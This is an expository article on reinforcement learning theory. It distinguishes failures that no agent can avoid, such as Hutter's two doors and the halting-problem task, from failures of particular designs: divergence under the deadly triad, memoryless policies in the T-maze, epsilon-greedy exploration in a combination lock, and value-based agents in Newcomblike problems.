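# Whether reinforcement learning agents of any design can fail on tasks, or only particular designs

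## What does it mean to say that a reinforcement learning agent fails on a task?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from rewards instead of worked examples. After each action the agent takes, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent then takes its next action. Researchers have found many things that agents cannot do. Many of these results apply to only one kind of agent, while others hold for every possible agent. The sentence "reinforcement learning agents fail on this task" could describe either kind of result, and readers can't tell which unless "agent" and "fail" are defined.

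### The basic loop

Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), illustrates the loop with a robot. The robot's actions move the motors in its limbs and wheels. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether some goal has been met. The *history* is the full record of actions, observations and rewards so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for each history. A *learning algorithm* changes the policy in response to rewards. According to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), the policy usually starts as a random assignment of actions to situations, and the algorithm gradually improves it.

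The *value* of a policy in a given environment is the total reward it yields on average. A sum of rewards over an endless future may be infinite, so theorists usually *discount* later rewards by giving a reward k steps away the weight γ^k, where γ is a fixed number below 1. Dividing the weighted sum by the sum of the weights gives a value between 0 and 1 if each reward lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, the first 459 steps carry 99% of the weight, so later rewards have little effect on the value. A policy is *optimal* for an environment if no other policy has a higher value there.

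Environments differ in how much of the past matters. In a *multi-armed bandit*, a row of slot machines with fixed odds, the reward depends only on which lever the agent just pulled. In a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, and the agent sees the state. Leike notes that most Atari games are MDPs if the last four frames count as one observation. In a *partially observable* MDP (POMDP), the agent sees only part of the state, as in a card game with hidden hands, so memory becomes useful. A *task* is an environment together with a goal, a standard of success and any limit on experience or computation.

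### What counts as the agent

People use the word "agent" for at least three things: a fixed policy, such as a trained network whose weights no longer change; a learning algorithm together with the policy it updates; and a whole system, such as a language model with a code interpreter, a file for notes and a script that retries failed attempts.

Theorists often make no distinction between a policy and a learner. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent as a function from histories to probabilities of actions, and states that "there is no real distinction between an agent and a policy". Because the history contains all the past rewards, even a program that presses buttons at random on its first day and plays well after a million steps can be described from the outside as following one unchanging rule for choosing actions from histories.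 *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) describes the inside of a finite agent, which has an internal state, a rule that updates the state after each observation, and a policy that picks an action based on the state. All the learning happens through the update rule. The paper's examples of such agents include DQN, the deep network that learned Atari games, and MuZero, which learned to plan with a model it had learned itself.

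*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* treats the policy and the learning algorithm as separate components of one learning entity, which is the more useful approach for interpreting experiments. Suppose a team trains a network on a thousand mazes, freezes it, and finds that it gets lost in a new one. The frozen policy has failed, but the test doesn't show whether the learning algorithm would also fail if it kept learning inside the new maze. Similarly, a model that cannot multiply long numbers unaided may do so easily with a code interpreter, so anyone reporting a failure has to say whether the interpreter was part of the agent. For general claims, it is safest to define an agent broadly, as whatever chooses actions from the history, including any learning it does along the way. A theorem about all agents in that sense covers both the frozen network and the learner.

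### What counts as failure

By one standard, an agent fails if its behaviour never comes to match the best policy, even with unlimited time. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) define a strong and a weak form of this standard in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the agent's shortfall from the best policy to shrink to zero. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only the average shortfall to shrink to zero, so an agent can keep making serious mistakes forever if they become rare enough.

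Another standard sets a budget, so the agent must be good enough after a million steps, or after a day on one machine. A third sets a fixed score, such as clearing 90% of the levels, whether or not any agent could reach it. An agent can easily meet one standard and fail another. A slow learner that needs ten billion steps to master a game succeeds in the limit but fails on a budget of a million. In the environment that Leike calls hell, the reward is always 0, whatever the agent does, so every policy is optimal and every policy misses any fixed score above 0. Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, declines to blame an agent for failing where no policy could succeed, which seems right, but such an agent still fails if the standard is a fixed score.

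Much of the theory judges an agent by its *regret* rather than its total reward. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines regret as the difference between the agent's expected total reward and that of an optimal policy for the same environment. An agent therefore has zero regret in an environment that gives the lowest possible reward whatever the agent does.

### Four claims

With agent, task and standard fixed, there are still four different things that a report of failure can assert.

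| Name | The claim | What refutes it, once the agents and tasks are specified |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated failure | Some agent fails on some task. | Success by all the agents on all the tasks |
| Design failure | One task defeats every agent of a named class. | One agent of that class that solves the task |
| No all-round agent | Every agent fails on some task, perhaps a different one for each. | One agent that solves all the tasks |
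| Unsolvable task | One task defeats every agent. | One agent, of any design, that solves the task |

An unsolvable task is the strongest of these. If one exists, every agent in every class fails on it, so every agent fails on at least one task. A design failure in a non-empty class implies an isolated failure, and so does the absence of an all-round agent. The converse of each implication is false.

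A design failure does not imply that no all-round agent exists, or vice versa. A task that needs memory may defeat every agent without memory, while some agent with memory solves it and every other task in the set. Conversely, each agent may fail on some task even though no single task defeats every agent in some broad class.

The most damaging mistake is to infer from "every agent fails on some task" that there is one task every agent fails on. Everybody has a birthday, but it doesn't follow that everybody was born on the same day. The two claims are easy to confuse because "no agent can do this" fits both. The abstract of Lattimore and Hutter's paper, for instance, reports a proof that no agent can satisfy the strong version of asymptotic optimality, which requires a single agent to do well in *every* environment of a class. The theorem therefore shows that each agent falls short in some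 environment, not that all agents fall short in the same one.

Some claims mix these forms. For example, the proofs that every computable agent fails on some task cover only computable agents, and the task can differ from one agent to the next.

### Two doors

The smallest example of a set of tasks where no single agent does well on every task comes from Hutter. He uses it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* and again in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, where he calls the outcomes heaven and hell. An agent must choose between two doors. In the first task, the left door gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the right door always gives 0. In the second task, the rewards are swapped. The agent cannot tell which task it is in before it chooses a door, and it cannot come back out afterward.

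Hutter considers agents that pick a door deterministically. Agents that choose at random also fall short on at least one of the two tasks. If an agent goes left with probability p, then p is the same in both tasks, because the agent sees the same thing in both. Its value is p when the left door has the reward and 1 − p when the right door has it, and the optimum is 1 each time. The two shortfalls, 1 − p and p, add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. An agent minimizes the larger shortfall by tossing a fair coin, which makes it fall short by exactly 1/2 in both tasks. With n doors, only one of which has the reward, the probabilities of the n choices add up to 1, so the agent picks some door with probability at most 1/n. In the task where that door has the reward, the agent falls short by at least 1 − 1/n.

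This argument does not depend on how the agent works. Perfect memory, unlimited computing power and the best learning algorithm there is would not help, because the evidence they need arrives after the agent has made the only choice that counts. Each task is still trivial on its own, since "always go left" solves one and "always go right" solves the other.

The result requires both conditions. If the agent can leave a room that gives no reward, it can try the left door, check for a reward and switch if there is none. At γ = 0.99, this loses 1% of the total value in one task and nothing in the other. If a sign marks the good door, a single agent that can read it solves both tasks. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that mistakes are not final. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) points to the field's focus on environments where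 an agent can recover from every mistake.

Whether an agent fails also depends on the standard used to judge it. Regret is measured from the first step, so by that standard the agent behind the wrong door has failed completely. Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best that anyone could do *from its present position*. Behind the wrong door the best anyone could do is 0, so the same agent counts as optimal from then on, a consequence that Lattimore and Hutter themselves call unfortunate.

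With equal weights, every agent has the same average over the two tasks, because p/2 + (1 − p)/2 is 1/2 for every p. No agent does at least as well as another on both tasks and better on one, because any gain in one task is an equal loss in the other. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved a similar result for the class of all computable environments. Every policy is Pareto optimal over that class, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. This is true even of a policy that ignores its observations. To prefer one agent to another, we therefore have to weight some environments more heavily than others, or leave some out.

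### An agent with the answer written in

Most single tasks are solvable in principle for the same reason that each single door was easy. For any one environment, someone could build a policy that already contains the best action after each history and so has nothing to learn. This policy is a counterexample to the claim that every agent fails on the task.

An optimal policy exists under mild conditions. Leike and Hutter note that every environment in their class has one if the sets of actions and observations are finite, the rewards are bounded, and the discount weights have a finite sum. When the environment is known, one can find this policy by working back from each possible future to the present, averaging over what the environment may return and choosing the action with the highest average result at each step. *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*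 describes this as a purely computational problem that involves no learning.

This argument doesn't show that a computer program can carry out the policy. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) shows that if the environment and the discounting are computable, then for any margin ε there is a computable policy within ε of the optimum. For exactly optimal policies, it proves only that they are computable *in the limit*: a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on a right action, but nothing signals that they have settled. This is because two actions may have equal values. Calculating the values to more and more digits will eventually reveal any difference, but it can't prove that they are equal.

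If the score is discounted, a computable policy can be near-optimal even in an environment that is not computable. Leike's thesis uses a lookup table to show that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to the top score on a measure of general intelligence, and the same method works for a single environment. At γ = 0.99, a policy that looks up the optimal action for every history that can arise in the first 459 steps is within 0.01 of the optimum, whatever it does afterwards. The table is finite, so a program can contain it. In a deterministic environment the table has 459 entries, because only one history can occur. If the environment picks randomly between two responses at each step, the table has about 10^138 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

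An agent with the answer written in is a counterexample to the claim that no agent can solve the task, even though it has not learned anything and so is not what people want from reinforcement learning. Requiring the agent to learn does little to defend the claim, because a learner can start from a policy that happens to be right, as a random one sometimes will be, and use an update rule that leaves highly rewarded behaviour unchanged. To exclude such agents, one must either name the class of agents under discussion, which turns the claim into one about a design, or require the same agent to handle several tasks that have different answers. People usually mean the second when they say "learn".

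An impossibility result about all agents must therefore rest on something other than the difficulty of one ordinary task. It usually rests on a family of tasks, often with a limit on experience. Hutter gives a second example of this kind, in which only one output is correct. For instance, an agent might have 100 tries at a lock with 10,000 combinations. Whatever the agent's design, its chances of success on the 10,000 possible locks add up to at most 100, so for at least one combination its chance is at most 1%. But for any given lock, an agent with the right combination built in succeeds on the first try, so the limit of 100 tries does not establish an impossibility result for a single lock.

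A family of two tasks, each with a different rewarding door, can be combined into a single task in which a coin toss at the start decides which door gives the reward. Every agent has a value of 1/2 in this task, which is also the optimum, so no agent fails if failure is measured by regret, but all of them fail if success requires a score of 0.9. A single task can therefore "defeat every agent" just because the required score is unattainable, so it is worth checking whether any agent could have reached it.

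Unlike limits on experience, limits on computation or memory can make every realistic agent fail on a single task. For example, if a task's solution takes 10^138 table entries to write down and no shorter program produces it, no machine can store the solution.

Some goals have no best policy, and others have one that no program can follow. Suppose that an agent may stop at any step n and then receives a single undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/n. Stopping later would always have earned more, and never stopping earns nothing, so no policy is optimal, although an agent can come as close to 1 as it likes. Now suppose that the environment gives a reward of 1 for each correct answer about whether the n-th computer program ever halts. An optimal policy exists mathematically, and a lookup table can come within 1% of its discounted score. But a program that made only finitely many mistakes, even with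 the help of past rewards, would yield a method for deciding which programs halt, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there is none. Every computable agent therefore fails this task if success means being right at every step after some point. Writing the answer into the agent works for other tasks but not for this one, because the environment is not computable either.

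## Which failures come from the workings of one method?

Three standard examples of design failure are value estimates that grow without limit, decisions made without memory, and exploration by random action. All three are small enough to work through by hand, so the reader can see which part of the agent causes the failure and what to replace it with.

### Estimates that grow without limit

A value-based agent estimates how much future reward each state or action will bring. Many such agents use *temporal-difference learning*. After moving to a new state, the agent adds the reward it just received to its discounted estimate for the new state, then shifts its estimate for the old state towards that sum. Correcting one estimate with another is called *bootstrapping*, and it lets the agent learn before an episode is over. Most problems have too many states for a table with one entry each, so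 the agent computes its estimates from a smaller set of adjustable weights. With this method, called *function approximation*, changing the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others.

Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, show how this can go wrong with an example they credit to John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy. There are two states, A and B, and a single weight, w. The estimate for A is w and the estimate for B is 2w. A always leads to B and every reward is 0, so both true values are 0 and w = 0 would be exactly right. Now suppose the agent only ever updates its estimate for A. With step size α and discount γ, each update is

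w ← w + α(2γw − w) = w(1 + α(2γ − 1)).

The multiplier is above 1 whenever γ is above 1/2. At α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 it is 1.08, so w grows about 2,200-fold in 100 updates. A smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't stop it. Each update raises the estimate for B by twice as much as the estimate for A, so the gap between A's estimate and its target keeps widening.

Updates at B would supply the missing correction. If the episode ends at B, the target there is 0 and an update multiplies w by 0.6, so one update at each state multiplies w by 1.08 × 0.6 = 0.648. An agent that learns from its own path always gets this correction, because it can't pass through A without reaching B. In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's full example, B mostly leads back to itself, and an update there shrinks w by only about 4%. Updating A and B equally often is then not enough, since 1.08 × 0.96 is still above 1. But an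 agent following its own path would stay at B for many steps, updating it many times for each update at A. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) has a similar two-state example in which the data cover both states but give one of them 99% of the weight. The correct value of the learned parameter is again 0, and the updates push the parameter away from 0.

Baird had already published a larger counterexample in *Residual Algorithms* (1995). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as five outer states that all lead to one inner state, with weights that grow without bound if the agent samples all six states equally often. The survey traces the instability to the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and *off-policy* learning, which means learning about one policy from data that another policy produced. Researchers call this combination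 the *deadly triad*.

The survey's claim that any two of the three conditions are safe together is a little too simple. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a guarantee for agents that learn on-policy, from their own behaviour, but only for linear estimates (weighted sums of features). Gordon proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* that the weights of two popular algorithms may oscillate forever but can't diverge. One of these algorithms was used to train TD-Gammon, a famous backgammon program. *Learning to Play* (2026) cautions that two of the three conditions may be enough to cause instability.

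Several design changes stop the growth in the two-state example. The table starts from w = 1, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9.

| Design | w after 100 updates | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Updates at A only | about 2,200 | Grows without limit |
| The same, but the target uses a frozen copy of w, refreshed every 100 updates | 1.8 | Grows without limit |
| Updates at A and B in turn, with the episode ending at B | 4 × 10^−10 | Goes to 0 |
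| The target is the total reward that actually followed | 0.00003 | Goes to 0 |
| Separate estimates for A and B, starting at 1 and 2 | A at 1.8, B at 2 | Stays there |
| Baird's residual gradient | 0.0013 | Goes to 0 |

Separate estimates are stable but wrong because the agent has no data about B. Baird's method directly reduces the squared gap (2γw − w)², accounting for how w affects both estimates. According to the survey, its drawback is that in general it converges to a different answer from ordinary temporal-difference learning.

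The frozen copy, or *target network*, is the usual remedy in deep reinforcement learning, but van Hasselt and colleagues note that it only slows the divergence in this example. While the copy stays fixed, w climbs towards 1.8 times the copy's value, and the next copy starts from there. Lee (2026) proves in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* that target networks guarantee convergence under explicit conditions. In particular, a long enough refresh period works if repeatedly solving in full for each frozen target is itself stable. In this example, each full solution multiplies w by 1.8, so no refresh period will help.

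However, the triad does not always cause divergence. The deep Q-network (DQN) meets all three conditions and still learned to play many Atari games. Van Hasselt and colleagues ran 336 variants of it on 57 games, three times each. No true value could exceed 100 in their set-up, so any estimate above 100 was too high. Plain Q-learning produced such estimates in 61% of runs, often above a million, but they never became unbounded and typically came back down. Bootstrapping after ten steps instead of one cut the share of runs with estimates above 100 from 94% to 21%. Replaying transitions with large errors more often, which makes the data more off-policy, raised the share from 52% to 77%.

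Impossible estimates occurred in 67% of runs with larger networks and 53% with small ones, although the researchers had expected larger networks to behave more like tables and so be more stable. Flexibility did help in the two-state example, where the estimates with one extra learnable parameter shot up at first but then recovered to 0.

An agent can also have bad estimates without failing at its task. In the two-state example, every policy earns 0, so the agent has zero regret even as its estimates grow without bound. Some Q-learning agents on Atari had impossibly high estimates, around 1,000, and still played reasonably well because they ranked the actions roughly correctly. Impossible estimates generally went with poor scores, though. Bad estimates cause a failure only when they change the agent's choices. Suppose an agent learns from a fixed record that contains only moves from A to B,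 and must then choose between a sure reward of 1 and entering A. After 100 updates it values A at about 2,200, so it enters A and earns 0.

### A cue seen only once

In the T-maze, which goes back to a 2001 paper by Bram Bakker, an agent walks along a corridor to a junction and must turn up or down to reach the reward. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) describes a version in which up and down are equally likely to be correct. The first cell shows the agent the correct turn, and the observations after that are the same whichever turn is correct.

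A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current observation alone. As with the two doors, its chances of choosing correctly in the two versions add up to 1, so it is right half the time on average, or less often if it doesn't always reach the junction. Training can't improve on this, because no memoryless policy can make the turn depend on the cue. An agent with one bit of memory can solve the maze by storing "up" or "down" in the first cell and reading it at the junction.

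Unlike the agent at the two doors, though, this one had the evidence before it chose and threw it away.

Choosing actions at random can reduce the loss from missing memory but not eliminate it. Satinder Singh, Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan showed this in 1994 in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*. In essence, their example has two states that look identical to the agent. In one, pressing a red button gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to the other state, while pressing a blue button gives −1 and leaves it in place. In the other state, the buttons swap roles. A memoryless agent that always presses red receives 1 at most once and then −1 at every step. If it presses red with probability p, its long-run average reward is −(2p − 1)², so its best average is zero, which it gets by pressing each button with probability 1/2. An agent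 that remembers which button it pressed last can alternate and receive 1 at every step after at most one mistake.

An agent with enough memory to hold the cue may still not learn to keep it. A *transformer* is also limited by how much of its history it stores. The transformers that *AGaLiTe* (2023) trained for comparison stored 128 or 256 steps. If the corridor takes more steps than the transformer stores, the cue is no longer in its stored history when the agent reaches the junction.

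A *recurrent network* instead carries forward a fixed-size summary and rewrites it at each step. It could hold one bit indefinitely, but it has to learn to do so, and the training signal must travel back from the junction through every rewrite. *Memo* (2025) tested such an agent on a T-maze of 10,000 steps, and the agent never kept a perfect score for three consecutive checkpoints. The task is easier for transformers because attention connects the junction directly to the earlier memory. The recurrent agent's problem seems to be training rather than capacity, and training can be improved. *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning* (2021) reports large gains from preparing the network before training begins.

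An agent can also fail in a T-maze for reasons unrelated to memory. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) uses two mazes to separate two of the difficulties. In the passive maze, the agent sees the cue at the start. In the active maze, the cue is one step to the left of the start, away from the junction, and the benefit of stepping left comes only at the very end. An agent with perfect memory could still fail the active maze if it never connected that first step with the final reward, a problem known as *credit assignment*.

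Poor exploration may also cause failures, so *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) used an exploration policy tailored to the maze. The 2025 benchmark also includes an agent trained with access to the full state. If that agent also fails, lack of memory can't fully explain the failure.

### Twenty right choices in a row

An agent has to try actions before it can know which are good. Under the *ε-greedy* rule, it takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. *Agent Spaces* (2021) lists this rule among the simplest *undirected* methods of exploration. The random actions don't depend on what the agent has already tried.

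In one environment, an agent moves through a chain of 20 states and can see which state it is in. Each state has two actions. The right one leads to the next state and the wrong one ends the episode, and which one is right varies from state to state. The agent gets a reward only after taking the right action in the last state. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) calls this kind of environment a combination lock.

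An agent that acts at random gets through the chain with probability (1/2)^20, so its first reward takes 1,048,576 episodes on average. An ε-greedy agent whose estimates all start at 0 can't rank the actions until it finds that reward. If it breaks ties at random, it also needs 1,048,576 episodes on average. If it always breaks ties with the same default action, it may take far longer. For example, if ε is 0.1 and the default is wrong in ten of the states, the agent picks the right action in each of those states with probability only 0.05, and its first reward takes about 17 trillion episodes on average.

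An agent that records where each action led and heads for actions it hasn't tried loses only one episode to each wrong action. There are 20 wrong actions, so it fails at most 20 times and reaches the reward by the 21st episode. Trying all 40 actions takes at most 40 episodes. If the chain has 30 states, the random agent needs more than a billion episodes on average, while the recording agent needs at most 31.

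*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* draws the same contrast in terms of regret. Optimistic methods treat an action as good until experience shows otherwise. With suitable methods of this kind, regret grows only polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions and the length of the chain, whereas with ε-greedy it grows exponentially with the length.

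A tiny change can be enough. One example is a purely greedy agent that keeps a table of estimates but no record of transitions, starts every estimate at 1 instead of 0, and replaces the old estimate completely at each update. After one try, the estimate for a wrong action falls to 0, while the estimate for the right action stays positive. The agent therefore never repeats a mistake, and it too fails at most 20 times. So neither value estimates nor the lack of a recorded map causes the failures. A careful proof against ε-greedy has to rule out high starting estimates. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) does so in its lower bound by giving the agent one sample of every action in advance, because ε-greedy behaves differently depending on the default value of untried actions.

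Function approximation can also improve the result. In many published versions of the chain, the same action is right in every state. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) found that ε-greedy then solves the task, because a neural network easily generalizes from one state to the rest. The paper made the chain hard again by randomizing which action is right in each state. *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019) tested DQN on a related 20-step lock, where random action reaches the reward about once in a million episodes. DQN did best with very little random action, which suggests that its greedy choices explored better than random ones would have.

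Even in the hard chain, ε-greedy fails only when its time is limited. As *Agent Spaces* notes, it has some chance of taking every path in a finite decision process, so it will eventually reach the reward. The recording agent's advantage depends on seeing whether it is still on course. If the environment hid this, a record of transitions would be of little use.

### Where the feature enters the proof

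A proof that relies on a feature of the agent applies only to agents with that feature. We can find the feature by looking for the step that would be false of some other agent. In the T-maze, that step is that the agent turns upward with the same probability in both versions. In the chain, it is that every episode has an independent one in 1,048,576 chance of success. The two-door argument has the same step as the T-maze argument, but the two-door environment makes it true of every agent.

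It also matters how wide a class of agents the proof covers. Every memoryless agent fails the T-maze. Meeting the deadly triad's three conditions doesn't guarantee failure, since DQN meets them and plays Atari well. The two-state example proves failure only for agents with those exact estimates, that update rule and data from A alone.

Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, describes a failure of some model-based agents that could easily be blamed on a wider class. These agents learn their model with the "MuZero loss", which scores a model on how well it predicts later rewards, not on whether it predicts the right states. In the example, the environment moves at random to one of two states. One gives a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right, and the other does the reverse. A perfect model also picks one of the two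 states at random, so half the time it picks the wrong one and its reward prediction is off by 1, for an average squared error of 1/2. A false model with a single state that gives a reward of 1/2 for either action scores better, because its prediction is always off by 1/2, for an average squared error of 1/4.

Training on this loss therefore favours the false model, even with unlimited data, and the false model gives the best policy a value of 1/2 when its true value is 1. This failure comes from the loss, so it is not evidence that model-based agents fail in random environments. According to the theory that Jiang reviews, a model chosen to make the observed transitions as probable as possible gives accurate values, provided that the true model is among the candidates and the data cover the relevant states and actions.

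## What happens when the environment responds to the agent's policy?

In the two-state example, the agent's estimates were wrong, and the remedies worked by correcting them. A value-based agent can also fail with correct estimates if the environment responds to the agent's policy as well as its actions.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with self-driving cars. Suppose a car picks careful or aggressive driving at random each day, and other drivers can't tell which it has picked. Careful driving makes journeys longer but leads to fewer accidents, so it looks like the better choice. Now suppose thousands of cars drive carefully every day. Other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks and start cutting them off, so journeys become much longer and part of the safety benefit disappears. The same careful manoeuvre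 now has different consequences because it comes from a different policy.

Bell and colleagues model such cases with a *Newcomblike decision process*, an MDP in which the rewards and next states may depend on the agent's policy as well as on the current state and action. "Policy" here means the probabilities with which the agent currently chooses its actions. The environment responds to every agent by the same rule, unlike an environment built to defeat a particular agent. Most of the results assume that the response is continuous, so a small change in the policy makes only a small change in the rewards and transitions.

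### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb, in 1969. A player faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing, or left it empty if it expected two-boxing.

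Bell and colleagues turn this into a learning task with smaller rewards and many rounds. The agent one-boxes with probability p. The predictor knows p and puts a reward of 10 in the opaque box with probability p. The transparent box always holds 5. On average, one-boxing is therefore worth 10p and two-boxing 5 + 10p, and the policy as a whole earns

p · 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.

Two-boxing yields 5 more than one-boxing at every value of p, but the policy's average reward rises with p. The best policy always one-boxes and earns 10 per round, while a policy that always two-boxes earns 5. An agent that starts by mixing evenly finds that one-boxing yields 5 and two-boxing yields 10, so it two-boxes more. By the time p has fallen to 0.1, the two actions yield 1 and 6. Both estimates are still correct, and two-boxing still looks better by 5, but the agent's average reward has dropped from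 7.5 to 5.5.

It matters that the predictor responds to the probability and not to the action. In most versions of the problem, the predictor foresees the action itself with some fixed accuracy, and Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary MDP can describe those versions. With an accuracy of 90%, for example, one-boxing would earn an average reward of 9 and two-boxing 6, whatever the agent's policy, so a standard value-based agent would learn to one-box.

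### Why the agent can settle only on a ratifiable policy

Bell and colleagues call a policy *strongly ratifiable* if every action it ever takes has the highest expected value, given that the agent is following that policy. The term comes from a philosophical doctrine that a decision is rational only if the chosen acts still look best after the agent has decided. In Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to always two-box.

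Their main theorem concerns model-free, value-based agents that meet two conditions. In the limit, the agent must take only the actions with the highest estimated value, and if its policy converges, its estimates must approach the true values under the limiting policy. If such an agent's policy converges, the limiting policy is strongly ratifiable in every state the agent visits infinitely often. To see why, suppose the limiting policy kept taking an action that was worse than some alternative. The estimates would eventually reflect the difference, and the agent would stop taking that action, so the policy could not have been the limit.

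The second condition holds for agents that keep a table of estimates, try every action infinitely often and use suitable learning rates, provided the response is continuous. Bell and colleagues prove this for Q-learning and two related update rules.

If the agent may stop exploring, we can conclude only that all the actions the limiting policy takes must have equal value. Actions it never takes may be better. Always one-boxing meets this weaker condition. If a purely greedy agent's estimates start at 0 and it happens to one-box first, it will receive 10 and never try anything else. The lack of exploration that made the agent fail in the 20-state chain can therefore help it here.

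Some optimal policies fail even the weaker test. In one of the paper's examples, the first of two actions always gives a reward 1 higher than the second, but both rewards are reduced by 100(p − 1/2)², where p is the agent's probability of choosing the first action. The best policy sets p at 0.505 and gets an average reward of about 0.5. The only strongly ratifiable policy always takes the first action and gets −24.

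There may also be several ratifiable policies, some worse than others. Suppose an agent plays against an opponent that follows the same policy, and the agent receives a reward of 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 otherwise. Always choosing a is ratifiable, but so is always choosing b, which earns only 1. A third ratifiable policy chooses a with probability 1/3 and earns 2/3 on average.

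### Agents that never settle

The theorem does not establish whether the agent converges at all. Bell and colleagues prove that every continuous Newcomblike process has a strongly ratifiable policy, but some agents can't reach one.

Their simplest example is Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in 1976. Death will visit either Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and a traveller must choose a city. Death knows the traveller's policy and goes where he expects the traveller to be. In the learning version, the agent chooses Damascus with probability p, and so does Death. The agent earns 10 if they miss each other and 0 if they meet. Damascus is therefore worth 10(1 − p) and Aleppo 10p, so the policy earns 20p(1 − p) on average. The maximum is 5, at p = 1/2, and this optimal policy is also the only ratifiable one.

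An ε-greedy agent still can't converge to it, because at every step the agent strongly favours one city. While it favours Damascus, Death is usually there too, and the agent's rare trips to Aleppo earn high rewards. Eventually the agent's estimate for Aleppo exceeds its estimate for Damascus, so the agent switches, and so does Death. If the agent never stops exploring but does so with ever smaller probability, it keeps switching cities forever, and its average reward falls towards 0.

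A *softmax* agent can mix its actions, choosing each with a probability that rises smoothly with the action's estimated value. A temperature parameter controls how strongly the agent favours the action with the highest estimate, and lower temperatures favour it more. Bell and colleagues tested a softmax agent on a variant of Death in Damascus in which Aleppo still gives a reward of 5 when Death is there. The optimal and only ratifiable policy chooses Aleppo with probability 2/3. The temperature at step n was n^(−α), so it fell faster for larger α. They ran 20,000 simulations for each α in steps of 0.025, and 510,000 for each α in steps of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55.

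A run counted as successful if the agent valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more after 5,000 steps. This threshold makes sense because Aleppo is worth about 6.7 under the optimal mix but only 5 to an agent that always goes there. The agent converged reliably when it cooled slowly enough, and the success curve had a kink at α = 0.5.

Slow cooling doesn't always make an agent converge. In the *Repellor Problem*, which has three actions, an even mix is again the only ratifiable policy, and so the only one the agent could settle on. But close to that mix, each action gives a higher reward the more often the agent takes it, so a small accidental preference for one action grows. Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax agent whose temperature falls to 0 almost surely never converges on this problem, provided it explores forever and uses the same learning rate for every action.

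They conjecture, but do not prove, a similar result for a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win gives a reward of 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent chooses each action with the same probability as the agent. Five plotted runs of a softmax agent fit the conjecture. They also conjecture that an ε-greedy agent's long-run action frequencies never settle in this game. In five runs with ε = 0.01, the agent kept switching its favourite action, and each cycle took longer than the last.

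An agent that fails to converge does not necessarily earn little. The table gives average rewards per round, calculated from the paper's reward rules. Bell and colleagues do not report these figures.

| Task | Best policy | Ratifiable policy | ε-greedy agent, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | 10 | 5 | About 9.9 or 5, depending on its early choices |
| Death in Damascus | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
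| Repellor Problem | 2.03 | 2.03 | 0.01 |
| Rock-paper-scissors with costly losses | 0 | −3 | −0.09 |

In the rock-paper-scissors game, the ratifiable policy is an even mix, which is the worst possible policy. An agent that always plays rock against an opponent with the same policy always draws and scores 0, the best possible score. An ε-greedy agent comes close to this score because it is nearly predictable at any moment, although it never settles on one action.

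In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent values each action at the average reward it has received for that action. If it starts by two-boxing, it will normally keep two-boxing, because the opaque box is empty on the rare rounds when it tries one-boxing. If it starts by one-boxing, an occasional round of two-boxing yields 15 and makes two-boxing look better. The agent switches but then gets only 5, and after a round or so the average for two-boxing falls back below 10, so it returns to one-boxing. It one-boxes in about 98% of rounds without ever converging to one-boxing. The theorem does not rule this out, so it doesn't establish that every value-based agent earns much less than the optimum in this problem.

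### Agents that adjust their policies directly

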